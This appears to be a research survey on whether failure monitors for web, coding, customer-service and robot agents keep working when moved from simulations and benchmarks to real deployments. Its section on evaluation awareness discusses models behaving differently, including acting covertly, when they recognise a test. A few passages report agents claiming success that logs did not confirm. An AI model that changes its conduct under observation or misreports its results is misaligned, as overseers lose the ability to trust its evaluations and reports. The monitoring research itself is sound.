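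Replicas of websites make experiments repeatable, partly by leaving out what makes real sites unpredictable. For *REAL*, Garg, Caples and colleagues (2025) built copies of 11 well-known sites, including Airbnb, Amazon and Gmail. They fixed all prices, stock levels and dates, logged the agent in beforehand, and omitted CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to block automated visitors. Other researchers have added some of that unpredictability back. *WebForge* (2026) includes pop-ups, cookie dialogs and network delays in its generated sites. For *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) simulated network faults, server faults and malicious pop-ups on three existing benchmarks, and agents' success rates dropped significantly.

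*WebHarbor* (2026) provides the closest available comparison of replicas with live sites. It presents 153 website replicas that coding agents built and volunteers checked, and it tests four agents on the 15 live sites in the WebVoyager benchmark and on replicas of them.

| Agent | Success on live sites | Success on replicas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% | 10.0 |
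| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | 10.2 |

The agents ranked in the same order on live sites and replicas, but the gaps between them changed. GPT-5.1 was 10.5 points behind the larger Qwen model on live sites but only 1.7 points behind on replicas. Its failure rate was 44% on live sites and 25% on replicas. If a monitor detected half of all failures and raised false alarms on 10% of healthy runs in both settings, the higher failure rate alone would raise its precision from 63% on replicas to 80% on live sites. Nobody has shown that the detection and false-alarm rates would stay the same.

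Some of the difference arises because tasks on live benchmark sites become outdated or blocked. *WebHarbor* found that 22% of WebVoyager's tasks were out of date because the sites had changed. Bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, which uses 136 live sites. How evaluators count these tasks can change the failure rate considerably. GPT-5 scored 42.3% on Online-Mind2Web in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), but 57.7% in results listed in *WebHarbor*, which exclude invalid trials such as those that ended at a CAPTCHA, though the two tests also used different agent software. Operators of deployed agents can't exclude blocked runs, because the customer's task remains undone.

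Failure rates on live sites have also fallen quickly. When *An Illusion of Progress* (2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, most agents completed about 30% of its tasks. By November 2026, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the WebHarbor replicas completed 70.4%, again excluding invalid trials. If a monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, its precision falls as failures become rarer.

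Live sites affect how runs fail as well as how often. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks, such as buying a product or applying for a job, across 144 live sites. It intercepted the final request so that no order or application went through. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks. The study had no matching replica sites, so this low score alone does not measure the gap between replicas and live sites, but the run records are useful for thinking about monitors.

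Sonnet's failing runs had a median of 120 tool calls, compared with 64 for its successful runs. Zhang and colleagues attribute many long failures to repeated attempts to get past anti-bot barriers or make the final submission. GPT-5.4 completed 6.5% of the tasks and averaged only 13 calls, because it tended to quit early. An alarm set at 100 calls, based on Sonnet's runs, would catch at least half of Sonnet's failures, but GPT-5.4's average means that at most 13% of its runs could have reached 100 calls. For six of the eight models, many failing runs reached the final confirmation page and stopped there. Such a run can look healthy until its last step, and benchmarks that only involve finding information have no confirmation step.

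Scoring is also harder on live sites. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) notes that constant changes to a site make it difficult to check automatically whether the agent succeeded. Evaluators often use an LLM judge instead, then use its verdicts as the labels for testing other monitors. They can't rely on the agent's own report. In *WebPageBench* (2026), agents claimed success far more often than the log of page events confirmed it, and the size of the gap depended on the software around the model.

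Zhang and colleagues compared their judge with human reviewers. The two agreed on 93.5% of Sonnet's runs and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's, but they never passed the same GPT-5.4 run. Of its 153 runs, the judge passed 10 and the reviewers passed 13. An agreement rate of 85.0% means they disagreed on 23 runs, which is possible only if the two sets of passes don't overlap. If someone used the judge's labels to measure a monitor's false-alarm rate on GPT-5.4, the "healthy" group would contain only runs that the reviewers had failed.

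*AdvSim2Real* (2026), one of the few tests that measured a judge as well as the agent, reported a more encouraging result. Its agents trained in a web world model, which predicts how a page will respond to each action, and then ran in a real browser. There, a strict check examined the submitted form and verified that the agent had left protected fields alone. The judge accepted between 7.5% and 10.4% of the runs that failed this check and rejected none that passed, so as a failure monitor it would detect about 90% of failures with no false alarms. The browser still displayed the benchmark's own pages, so the test did not include anti-bot barriers or changing content.

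### Codebases

Coding benchmarks can run the real software, so the best evidence of a gap is about scoring and comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. A change passes SWE-bench Verified if it passes the project's tests, but in a real project a maintainer must also approve it.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 changes written by five models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. After this adjustment, approval was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, and about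 half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes ranged from poor style to breaking other code and not fixing the reported problem.

The study's conditions differed from normal work. The agents could not revise a change after feedback, and the maintainers worked without the projects' usual automated checks. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current agents may do better. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that a project's tests can reject valid solutions if they were written to confirm one particular change. METR found this problem in only one of 27 issues it checked, which suggests that the tests in its sample were mainly too lenient.

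Judging runs by whether maintainers would accept them, instead of whether they pass the tests, affects a monitor's measured accuracy even if the runs stay the same. Suppose 600 of 1,000 runs pass the tests and maintainers would reject half of those. A monitor flags 80% of the runs that fail the tests and 5% of the runs that pass, whether or not a maintainer would reject the passing ones.

| | Tests decide | Maintainers decide |
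|---|---|---|
| Failing runs | 400 | 700 |
| Failing runs flagged | 320 | 335 |
| Healthy runs flagged | 30 | 15 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 48% |
| Precision | 91% | 96% |

The monitor raises the same 350 alarms in both columns. Its precision improves slightly, but it now misses 365 failures instead of 80. An operator who checked only whether the alarms were correct would not notice the additional misses. How many of the 365 matter depends partly on the team, since some teams would not want an alarm about poor style.

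### Users

*Lost in Simulation* and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* both replaced the simulated customers of τ-bench with people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 451 people played the customer across 165 airline and retail tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of these conversations. With most general-purpose models as the customer it did better, reaching as much as 77.8%. The customers' messages differed in several ways:

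| Share of customer messages | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give their details all at once, while real customers often gave them only when the agent asked. A monitor tuned on simulated customers could mistake an ordinary series of follow-up questions for a sign that the agent was struggling.

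*Lost in Simulation*, which used GPT-4o as the agent on 18 retail tasks, found that conversations with people and with simulators had similar numbers of turns and actions, so a telemetry monitor might be affected less by the change of customer than one that uses text. But the agent used polite phrases in 52.0% of its messages to simulated customers and 41.1% of its messages to people. This difference might explain why Naagarajan and Streif found that a text monitor that used only the agent's messages was sensitive to a change of customer.

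Overall success rates can hide larger differences between tasks. The researchers grouped tasks by how often the agent had succeeded in five attempts with simulated customers (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%) and chose equal numbers from each group, so the average was 50%. With participants from the United States, the average was 45.2%, but the typical difference at a given difficulty level was 15.1 points. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with simulators, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Some of that rise could be due to chance, since an agent can fail five times in a row on a task it is able to complete. Chance is less likely to explain the drop from 60% to 39.0% on the moderately difficult tasks.

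The kinds of failure differed as well. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations of each type and decided who was responsible.

| Source of failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

If a customer leaves out part of a request, the agent may carry out the rest correctly, and a monitor looking for the agent's mistakes will have little to detect. The figures may overstate how often this happens in deployment, because the participants were following written instructions they could misread, whereas real customers know what they want, even if they may explain it badly.

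People and τ-bench's automatic check also disagreed about success. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, participants judged 70.6% of the officially failed conversations successful, and 33% of the officially successful ones failures or only partly successful. Either can be wrong. A customer will probably be satisfied by a false success of the kind Advani studied, and a check that requires an exact match with the expected database can reject an acceptable alternative. A monitor tuned on database records could therefore detect quite different failures from one tuned on customer complaints.

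### When the agent recognises a test

An agent may also recognise that a setting looks like a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and change its behaviour as a result. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model might behave well because it is being tested, or behave badly because it has detected that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A monitor's developers would then have too few examples of misconduct in the first case, and examples that rarely occur in deployment in the second.

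Models can often distinguish benchmark environments from real ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe on the activations of six models separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. A monitor that learns from a benchmark what healthy activations look like could therefore mistake signs of a test for signs of health. However, the probe may have detected differences in the prompts' subject or style that don't affect behaviour.

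Models are less likely to recognize a test when it is more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares GPT-5.2 in production, in simulated deployments and in traditional handcrafted tests. On three measures of evaluation awareness, rates in simulated deployments were within 2.6 times the production rates, and much closer to them than rates in comparable traditional tests were. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses real tasks from UK AI Security Institute staff's own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. Even in a realistic environment, a task that no company would yet give to an AI may look like a test.

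Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who found a compliance gap above 1% in only five of 25 models, and Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' stated awareness of being tested had little effect on their behaviour. By contrast, *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which explicit reasoning about being tested reduced covert actions, and removing that reasoning increased them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares how often a language model mentions being tested in safety tests and in deployment traffic, warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Counting these mentions therefore will not settle how often recognising a test changes behaviour.

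These experiments measure the agent's behaviour, mostly safety-related behaviour such as complying with harmful requests or acting covertly. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* cites a finding by Li and colleagues that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests. The effect therefore probably matters more for monitors meant to catch deliberate misconduct than for those meant to catch mistakes such as a forgotten refund.

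## What happened when robot failure detectors left simulation?

Most of the evidence from websites, codebases and users concerns only the agent, but a few robotics experiments have tested the monitor itself in a new setting. Researchers built a failure monitor, which roboticists call a failure detector, on simulated runs and then tested it on real robots or on recordings of them. A policy, the program that controls the robot, takes the place of the agent.

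### Successful runs that looked like failures

*I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) targets failures in which the robot does something sensible other than what it was told to do, such as lifting the blue block instead of the red one. The detector is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text. It receives the instruction and one image assembled from several frames of the run, and classifies the run as a success or a failure.

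The researchers first fine-tuned PaliGemma2, a model with 3 billion parameters, on simulated runs. They then froze it and trained three small classifiers, called heads, attached to layers at different depths. The verdict is decided by a vote in which each head counts once and the model's own answer counts twice. The heads resemble probes, but they read the detector's activations rather than those of the policy it monitors.

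The simulated runs were all successful demonstrations from CALVIN, a benchmark of 34 tabletop tasks for a robot arm. To create a "failure", the researchers paired a run with the instruction for a different task of the same type. They built a real-world test set the same way from DROID, a collection of recordings of real robot arms. Half of the 276 items in this test set are mismatched.

Their results treat success as the positive class, so "recall" is the share of successful runs that the detector passed, and the remaining successful runs are false alarms. The detection rates below follow from the published accuracy, precision and recall. Each range covers a one-camera version and a two-camera version.

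| Test runs | Training data for the heads | Accuracy | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Simulated | 88–91% | 84–87% | 6–8% |
| Real | Simulated | 56–62% | 83–92% | 68–71% |
| Real | Simulated and real | 66–68% | 78–86% | 46–49% |
| Real | Real | 71–74% | 79% | 30–37% |

On real recordings, the simulation-trained detector still flagged most failures, but it also flagged about 70% of the successful runs. By these figures, it struggled to recognise successes, although Grislain and colleagues write that a model trained only on simulated data struggles to recognise real failures. If 1% of runs failed and an operator used the two-camera version, about one alarm in 10 would be correct at the error rates measured in simulation, and about one in 74 at those measured on real recordings.

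A misplaced threshold can cause this many false alarms, and without a published AUROC it is unclear whether the detector still scored failed runs above successful ones. Retraining the heads on about 6,000 real items helped, but they still flagged at least 30% of successful runs. The underlying model, tuned only on simulated runs, still cast two of the five votes, so the experiment does not show how well a detector trained entirely on real recordings would do. Heads trained on both simulated and real data did five or six points worse than heads trained on real data alone, but with 276 test items that gap may be chance.

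The detector was also less accurate than Qwen2.5-VL, a general 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers used without further training. Qwen2.5-VL judged 75% of the real runs correctly from two cameras, compared with 69% of the simulated runs. The difference may arise because such models are trained mostly on photographs and on few rendered scenes.

The simulation-trained detector caught 89% of 400 failures in RLBench, a second simulator with different objects and camera positions. Most of these failures were physical errors, such as a dropped object, which its training data had not included. The test contained no successful runs, so a detector that always raised the alarm would have scored 100%. Since this detector raised far too many alarms on the real recordings, the 89% is weak evidence that it could still tell successful runs from failed ones.

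### Adding real recordings

A year earlier, *AHA* (Duan, Pumacay et al., 2024) had reported a smaller loss. The researchers wrote a program that turned successful demonstrations in RLBench into failures, for example by leaving the gripper open or putting two steps in the wrong order, and used it to produce 49,000 training examples from 79 tasks. They added 765,000 general image items so that their vision-language model could still interpret ordinary pictures, but every robot failure in the training data was simulated.

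The model judged 70% of cases correctly on new RLBench tasks and 64% on RoboFail, a set of real failures by a robot arm. GPT-4o, given five examples, scored 61% and 57%. The model's lead shrank only from nine points to seven, but it was modest even on RLBench, and accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the errors were false alarms.

*Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) measured what each kind of training data contributed by training the same 8-billion-parameter vision-language model on simulated failures, on real recordings, or on both. The model had to check the robot's plan before the robot started, and check each completed step by comparing pictures from before and after. The "failures" in the real training data were again successes that the researchers had altered, either by changing the instruction or by replacing the final picture with the first one, as if the robot had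 achieved nothing.

RoboFail, UR5-Fail and RoboVQA are three collections of real runs that supplied no training data. The table gives the model's accuracy on each.

| Training data | Simulated test | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| 18,166 simulated examples | 82% | 69% | 72% | 66% |
| 12,710 real examples | 65% | 71% | 68% | 77% |
| Both | 85% | 78% | 83% | 85% |

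Training on simulated data raised accuracy by 17 points in the simulator but did not consistently help on real runs, where accuracy changed by +4, −1 and −9 points. Training on real recordings alone was not much better, perhaps because the recordings showed a different robot from the ones in the tests. Training on both raised accuracy by 10 to 13 points.

This conflicts with the I-FailSense result, where simulated data seemed to hurt performance. The studies differ in too many ways to tell why. Some of Guardian's gain may come from having more examples, since accuracy rose steadily as the researchers added data. Variety may also have helped, because a model trained on failures from a single source can learn to rely on features of that source, and adding a second source makes those features less useful.

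Training on the same data helped some other models much less. Pacaud and colleagues ran the released I-FailSense model on the completed steps in the three real collections, and it scored between 43% and 53%. After training on Guardian's data, it reached 76% on RoboFail but only 55% and 58% on the other two. A small classifier built on general-purpose image features scored between 42% and 52%.

Guardian and GPT-4o both scored 77% on the 140 completed steps in UR5-Fail. These steps are especially relevant to deployment because a policy controlled the robot on its own. Guardian outscored GPT-4o on RoboFail, 86% to 80%, but people operated the robot to produce those failures.

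The researchers also let the detector's alarms trigger a new plan or another attempt on a real robot arm. They used three tasks, each with 20 ordinary runs and 20 in which a person moved or swapped objects.

| Detector | Successful ordinary runs | Successful disturbed runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Same model without failure training | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

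The untrained detector helped when 85% of runs would have failed without it and seemed to do harm when 43% would have, as Vasudev and colleagues' inequality predicts. The drop from 34 to 28 is small enough to be chance, but an operator would still want to test a detector on ordinary runs before letting it interrupt them.

### Reading the policy's internal features

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure detector for robots that works like a probe. It monitors vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output movements. At each step, the detector passes the hidden state from the model's last layer through a network of one or two layers to produce a failure score. In the version that did best on new tasks, the scores add up over the run. Training requires labels only for whether each run succeeded, not for when it went wrong.

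The goal was a single detector that would work on tasks it hadn't been trained on. In simulation, it did almost as well on new tasks as on those from the training set, with mean AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.81 across four combinations of policy and simulator. On a real robot arm, the gap was much larger, with an AUROC of 0.64 on new tasks and 0.87 on training tasks.

The researchers trained the real-arm detector on real runs, so this drop does not measure the effect of moving from simulation to a real arm. They say their work leaves that transfer unclear. But the loss between tasks was three points in simulation and 23 points on the real arm, so the simulated loss was a poor guide to the real one.

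The real-arm figures are also less vulnerable to the shortcuts that inflate many benchmark scores. The researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, so a detector could not score better by recognising which tasks were hard. They also stopped all runs of a task after the same time, so a detector could not identify failures by counting steps.

In LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, a run stops as soon as the robot succeeds, so failing runs always last longest and a detector that only measured elapsed time would achieve a perfect AUROC. Gu and colleagues therefore scored every run at the length of the shortest run of its task, but did not adjust for differences in task difficulty. In SimplerEnv, a simulator designed so that policies perform much as they do on real robots, success rates ranged from 40% to 88%, so recognising hard tasks could account for some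 of the simulated scores.

Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks were harder for the detector because their failures had less in common. In LIBERO, one policy typically failed by making unstable movements that carried the arm out of the camera's view, and its hidden states in those runs clustered in one region. In plots of the real arm's hidden states, successes and failures were mixed together.

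### Reading the robot's movements

A detector can also ignore both the images and the policy's internals and use only the movement commands, much as a telemetry monitor uses tool calls. Many policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few, and then plan again, so each plan overlaps with the previous one. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, calculate two numbers from these plans. The temporal consistency error is the mean squared difference between the old and new plans where they overlap:

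TCE = (1/N) · Σ (a_old − a_new)²,

where the sum covers the N overlapping values. The action chunk magnitude is the overall size of the new plan:

ACM = √(Σ a_new²),

summed this time over the whole plan. The first is large when the policy keeps revising its plan, and the second when it commands big corrections. A network with about 24,000 parameters turns the history of both numbers, the elapsed time and a description of the task into a probability of failure.

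On new tasks in simulation, the detector had a mean AUROC of 0.74 over the first quarter of each run, nine points above SAFE's probe. Because the network also receives the elapsed time, some of this score may reflect the run's final length, as happened with the coding monitor that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested at the 25% mark.

For the real-world test, Huang and colleagues trained the detector and set its threshold in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen with a single type of arm. They then applied both, unchanged, to recordings of a two-armed humanoid robot running the same policy. The robot tried to pick up a pear 12 times and a milk carton 12 times. They compared their detector with SAFE's probe, trained in the same simulator, and with STAC-Single, a simple rule that flags disagreement between consecutive plans.

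| Detector | Correct on pear runs | Correct on carton runs |
|---|---|---|
| ActProbe | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| SAFE's probe | 2 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| STAC-Single | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

Huang and colleagues describe this as successful transfer, and ActProbe did beat both alternatives. But a detector that always raised the alarm, or one that never did, could have done at least as well. The first is right on every failure and the second on every success, so one of them must be right on at least 6 of the 12 runs.

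The lowest scores suggest that the thresholds were badly wrong. STAC-Single got all 12 pear runs wrong, which means it flagged every success and missed every failure. Most likely, all 12 runs had the same outcome and the threshold from the simulator put them all on the wrong side. This is a guess, because Huang and colleagues do not report how many runs succeeded.

In Gu and colleagues' experiments, STAC-Single, which treats disagreement between a policy's plans as a sign of failure, worked in simulation but not on a real robot arm. With a policy called π0-FAST, its AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.85 in the LIBERO simulator. On the real arm, with a version of the same policy tuned for real robots, it was 0.45 on one group of tasks and 0.38 on the other, so disagreement between plans was useless or even slightly misleading there. Recalibrating the threshold would not have fixed this, because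 AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

ActProbe's simulated tests give some reason to limit a detector's inputs. When Huang and colleagues added the position and speed of the robot's hand, the early AUROC on new tasks fell from 0.73 to 0.63 for one policy and from 0.73 to 0.69 for another, and did not change for a third. The extra inputs made less difference on tasks from the training set. In four of five categories, the detector also did worse when given a task description from an unrelated category than a version that received no description.

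The detector was more clearly useful when the researchers used it to cut short failing runs while a policy trained in LIBERO. They retrained the detector and reset its threshold at every update, so that it kept up with the improving policy. The policy reached its usual success rate with 2.9 times fewer simulated steps, though part of that saving came from restarting finished runs immediately.

### Learning from successes alone

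Some detectors learn what success looks like and treat large departures from it as failures, as Dubey's telemetry monitor does. They need no examples of failure, which are slow and sometimes dangerous to collect on a real robot. Sentinel, an earlier system by Agia and colleagues, combined a check that the policy's plans were consistent with a vision-language model. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of scoring departures from success. Its system, FAIL-Detect, uses conformal calibration to set a threshold that changes during the run.

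The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs that pass without an alarm. The best scores from each test averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. Choosing the best scores after the fact inflates both figures. The researchers also fitted the detectors separately for each task, so the similar results show that the method works in both settings, but not that a detector fitted in one would work in the other.

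Even small changes to the scene made the detector's thresholds less reliable on the real robot. The researchers crumpled the towel and placed a spatula beside it, or gave the robot a green towel when its training data contained only white and gray ones. With thresholds set on ordinary runs, most of the failure scores became less accurate, and in some cases the detector flagged nearly every run. The robot sometimes succeeded under the new conditions, but more slowly and with jerkier movements, so even its successes looked abnormal. In simulation, however, thresholds from ordinary runs still worked when the researchers moved a camera 10 centimetres during the run.

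Xu and colleagues found that thresholds fitted to successful runs from the new setting worked better. This recalibration requires only successful runs, but the robot rarely succeeded under the changed conditions. They also question whether every alarm on a clumsy success was a mistake, since a person might prefer to treat such a run as a failure.

### Failures that nobody scripted

I-FailSense, AHA and Guardian were trained on failures made by altering successful runs. To check whether their generated failures were realistic, Pacaud and colleagues ran a policy on 92 RLBench tasks and labelled three of its failures on each. The mix of failure types was similar to that in their generated data.

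A list of failure types can still leave out common failures. AHA's list has seven types, including a slipping grip and a wrong rotation. It omits robots that freeze and robots that work correctly but run out of time, and both failures happened in the SAFE experiments. In some of the slow runs, the person labelling the videos saw nothing wrong until the end, so a detector could hardly be expected to flag a problem sooner.

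*LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected failures that arose without being injected as six policies attempted 130 LIBERO tasks. It kept 2,178 situations from which the task could still be completed. The benchmark places a policy in one of these situations and measures whether it can recover. This is only indirectly relevant to failure detectors, because the benchmark does not test them and runs entirely in simulation.

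In the collected failures, one mistake can lead to another. A policy may miss a bowl, push it aside, and then repeat the same grasp where the bowl used to be. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that repeated attempts often made the situation worse. A scripted failure usually changes a single action, so training on scripted failures may give a detector few examples of these longer sequences.

Recovering from the collected failures was much harder for the policies than completing ordinary tasks. The researchers then added recovery demonstrations to the training data of two policies.

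| Policy | Training data | Ordinary tasks completed | Failures recovered from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Ordinary | 97.1% | 20.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | With recovery demonstrations | 96.6% | 25.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Ordinary | 86.5% | 17.8% |
| GR00T N1.5 | With recovery demonstrations | 87.2% | 21.2% |

The policies got better at recovering when a test began in a failed state, but hardly any better at completing ordinary tasks, where they had to handle failures as they arose. OpenVLA-OFT had little room to improve on these, but GR00T N1.5 had more. A detector trained on prepared failures might also struggle with failures that develop during a run, though the study did not test this.

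### Which inputs travelled best

Five of the detectors were trained only on simulated robot runs and then tested on real ones. The table compares each with an alternative that needed no training on simulated runs. The test sets differ, so the percentages are comparable only within a row, except those for ActProbe and SAFE's probe, which were tested on the same 24 runs.

| Detector | Input | Correct on real runs | Alternative |
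|---|---|---|---|
| I-FailSense | Images | 56–62% | 75%, Qwen2.5-VL |
| AHA | Images | 64% | 57%, GPT-4o with five examples |
| Guardian's model, simulated data only | Images | 66–72% | 65–75%, the same model untrained |
| ActProbe | Movements | 46% | At least 50%, a fixed verdict |
| SAFE's probe | Internal features | 21% | At least 50%, a fixed verdict |

Detectors that used images transferred best from simulation, but this seems mostly due to the general vision-language models they used, which had learned from large numbers of real pictures before being trained on robots. Only AHA clearly beat the alternative it was compared with. In the one direct comparison, a detector that used movements did better than one that used internal features, but 24 runs on one robot are too few to rank them, and neither was good enough to use.

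Much of the loss came from cameras and bodies, which text agents do not have. A person reviewed 300 of Guardian's judgements on real runs and traced between 68% and 93% of its errors, depending on the test set, to a wrong description of the pictures. Accuracy on completed steps also rose from 74% to 83% when the model received several camera views as separate images instead of one combined picture. A monitor of a text agent receives the exact tool call and reply, so it cannot misread them in this way. Text agents also don't go through anything like the change from one type of arm to a humanoid. The size of the drops in robotics is therefore a poor guide to what to expect for text agents.

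The threshold problem depends less on physics. I-FailSense and FAIL-Detect both raised too many false alarms on successful runs that looked different from the ones they had learned from. A text agent's successful runs can also change, for example when customers write short messages or a tool responds slowly. Unscripted robot failures also have parallels in text agents. A robot that freezes resembles the refund agent that stopped early in Mohammadi's live test, and one that keeps repeating a failed grasp resembles an agent that keeps retrying a broken tool.

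Recalibration should be easier for text agents, because a busy customer-service agent can produce thousands of runs in a day. Xu and colleagues evaluated their detectors on only 50 real runs, compared with 2,000 simulated ones, because every run on the robot took a person's time. The operator of a text agent still has to find out which runs succeeded, which is harder when the agent falsely reports success.

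## Do monitors that read behaviour and text carry over to a new deployment?

Among monitors for text agents, Dubey's telemetry monitor has been tested most directly for transfer. Dubey collected 2,823 runs and measured how well the monitor worked when the model, the tasks or the kind of failure changed. The agents ran on two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models are small or well behind the frontier, and only 770 of the runs used real tools, so the study is better evidence of how such a monitor fails than of how often it would fail on a current agent.

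### How the monitor raises an alarm

At each step, the monitor receives three groups of numbers, called channels. The first describes the text of the step, the second describes the model's uncertainty about its own words, and the third describes the action, including its type, timing and any error.

For each channel, a small network with fixed random connections predicts the next step from the previous ones. Dubey fits only the network's last layer, using healthy runs, which takes 1.7 seconds. The monitor calculates a step's surprise by comparing the prediction with what the agent did and dividing the error by its usual size in healthy runs.

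A failing agent may be only slightly unusual at each step, so the monitor accumulates surprise with CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), a method from the 1950s for spotting small, lasting shifts in a process:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − κ), with S_0 = 0.

Here z_t is the standardised surprise at step t, and κ is an allowance that keeps ordinary variation from building up. Suppose κ is 0.5, the alarm threshold is 2, and six steps have surprises of 0.3, −0.2, 1.1, 1.2, 1.0 and 1.3. The running sum is 0, 0, 0.6, 1.3, 1.8 and 2.6, so the alarm sounds at the sixth step, although no single surprise exceeded 1.3.

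The monitor keeps a separate sum for each channel and uses the largest as its score. To set the threshold, Dubey takes the highest score from each healthy validation run and picks a quantile of those scores, such as the 95th percentile for a false-alarm limit of 5%.

The running sum lets the monitor detect slow failures but also makes the monitor sensitive to harmless changes. Suppose a new model writes longer messages, which raises the average surprise of its healthy steps to 0.8. With the same allowance, the sum would rise by 0.3 per step, and a typical healthy run would pass the threshold at the seventh step. Scores would then depend largely on how long a run lasted.

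### A different model

Dubey ran Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on matched tasks with the same tools and the same failure-injection plan, then moved the monitor from one model to the other. In a second test, Dubey moved it to a smaller Qwen model.

| Model used to fit the monitor | Model monitored | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.527 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.885 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | About chance |
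| Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.556 |

When the monitor moved from Qwen to Llama, it also flagged 75% of healthy runs, so both its ranking and its threshold had failed. It worked well once Dubey recalibrated it on Llama's own healthy runs, so Llama's failures were detectable. The result for the smaller Qwen model is harder to interpret, because recalibration improved the monitor little there.

Moving the threshold alone could not have fixed the Llama result. Recalibration in this study also refits the monitor's predictions, which amounts to building a new monitor by the same method. That method also worked on Gemini, where a monitor fitted to Gemini's own runs reached 0.794.

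Cho and colleagues found a much smaller loss with their monitor, which maps the order of an agent's actions. They trained it on one model's runs and tested it on another's, using four models and three parts of tau2-bench. Its AUROC averaged 0.786 in these tests, compared with 0.877 when the training and test runs came from the same model.

The difference may come from the signals the monitors use. A map built from all four models' runs could reproduce each model's action sequences, which suggests that the tools and tasks largely determine which action comes next. Wording and timing probably vary more between models. Cho and colleagues also trained their monitor on both failed and successful runs, so it could learn which differences matter.

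Task difficulty may also explain part of their result, because all four models worked on the same tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues showed that a pooled AUROC can be high when a monitor only detects which tasks are hard. The part of the score that comes from task difficulty would carry over between models on one benchmark but could disappear in a deployment with new tasks. Cho and colleagues did not test transfer between models outside tau2-bench.

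Some model changes may harm a monitor's predictions much more than others. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, repeatedly trained an outcome predictor without one coding agent's data and then tested it on that agent. On SWE-bench Verified, the predicted probabilities were badly wrong for particular agents, but the evidence did not show a general problem. A replication on TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, was inconclusive. Success on one new agent is therefore weak evidence that a monitor will work on the next.

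### Different tools and tasks

A monitor can also lose its ability to tell failing runs from successful ones even when the agent's model stays the same. Naagarajan and Streif's text monitor fell close to chance when a different model played the customer, and *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) reports a similar drop after a change in what a search tool returned. That study trained a predictor on the first steps of a Qwen agent's runs under three conditions, labelled "clean", "shuffled" and "plausible". The predictor's AUROC was 0.796 under those conditions and 0.516 under a fourth, in which the search results conflicted.

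The predictor had learned, for example, that a long first thought or a hesitant tone often preceded failure. Under the fourth condition, the agent could still find good evidence later and recover, so a poor start was no longer a strong sign of failure. Yet the predicted failure rate of 71.7% was fairly close to the actual rate of 62.3%. An operator who compared only the number of alarms with the number of failures might have thought the monitor was working reasonably well.

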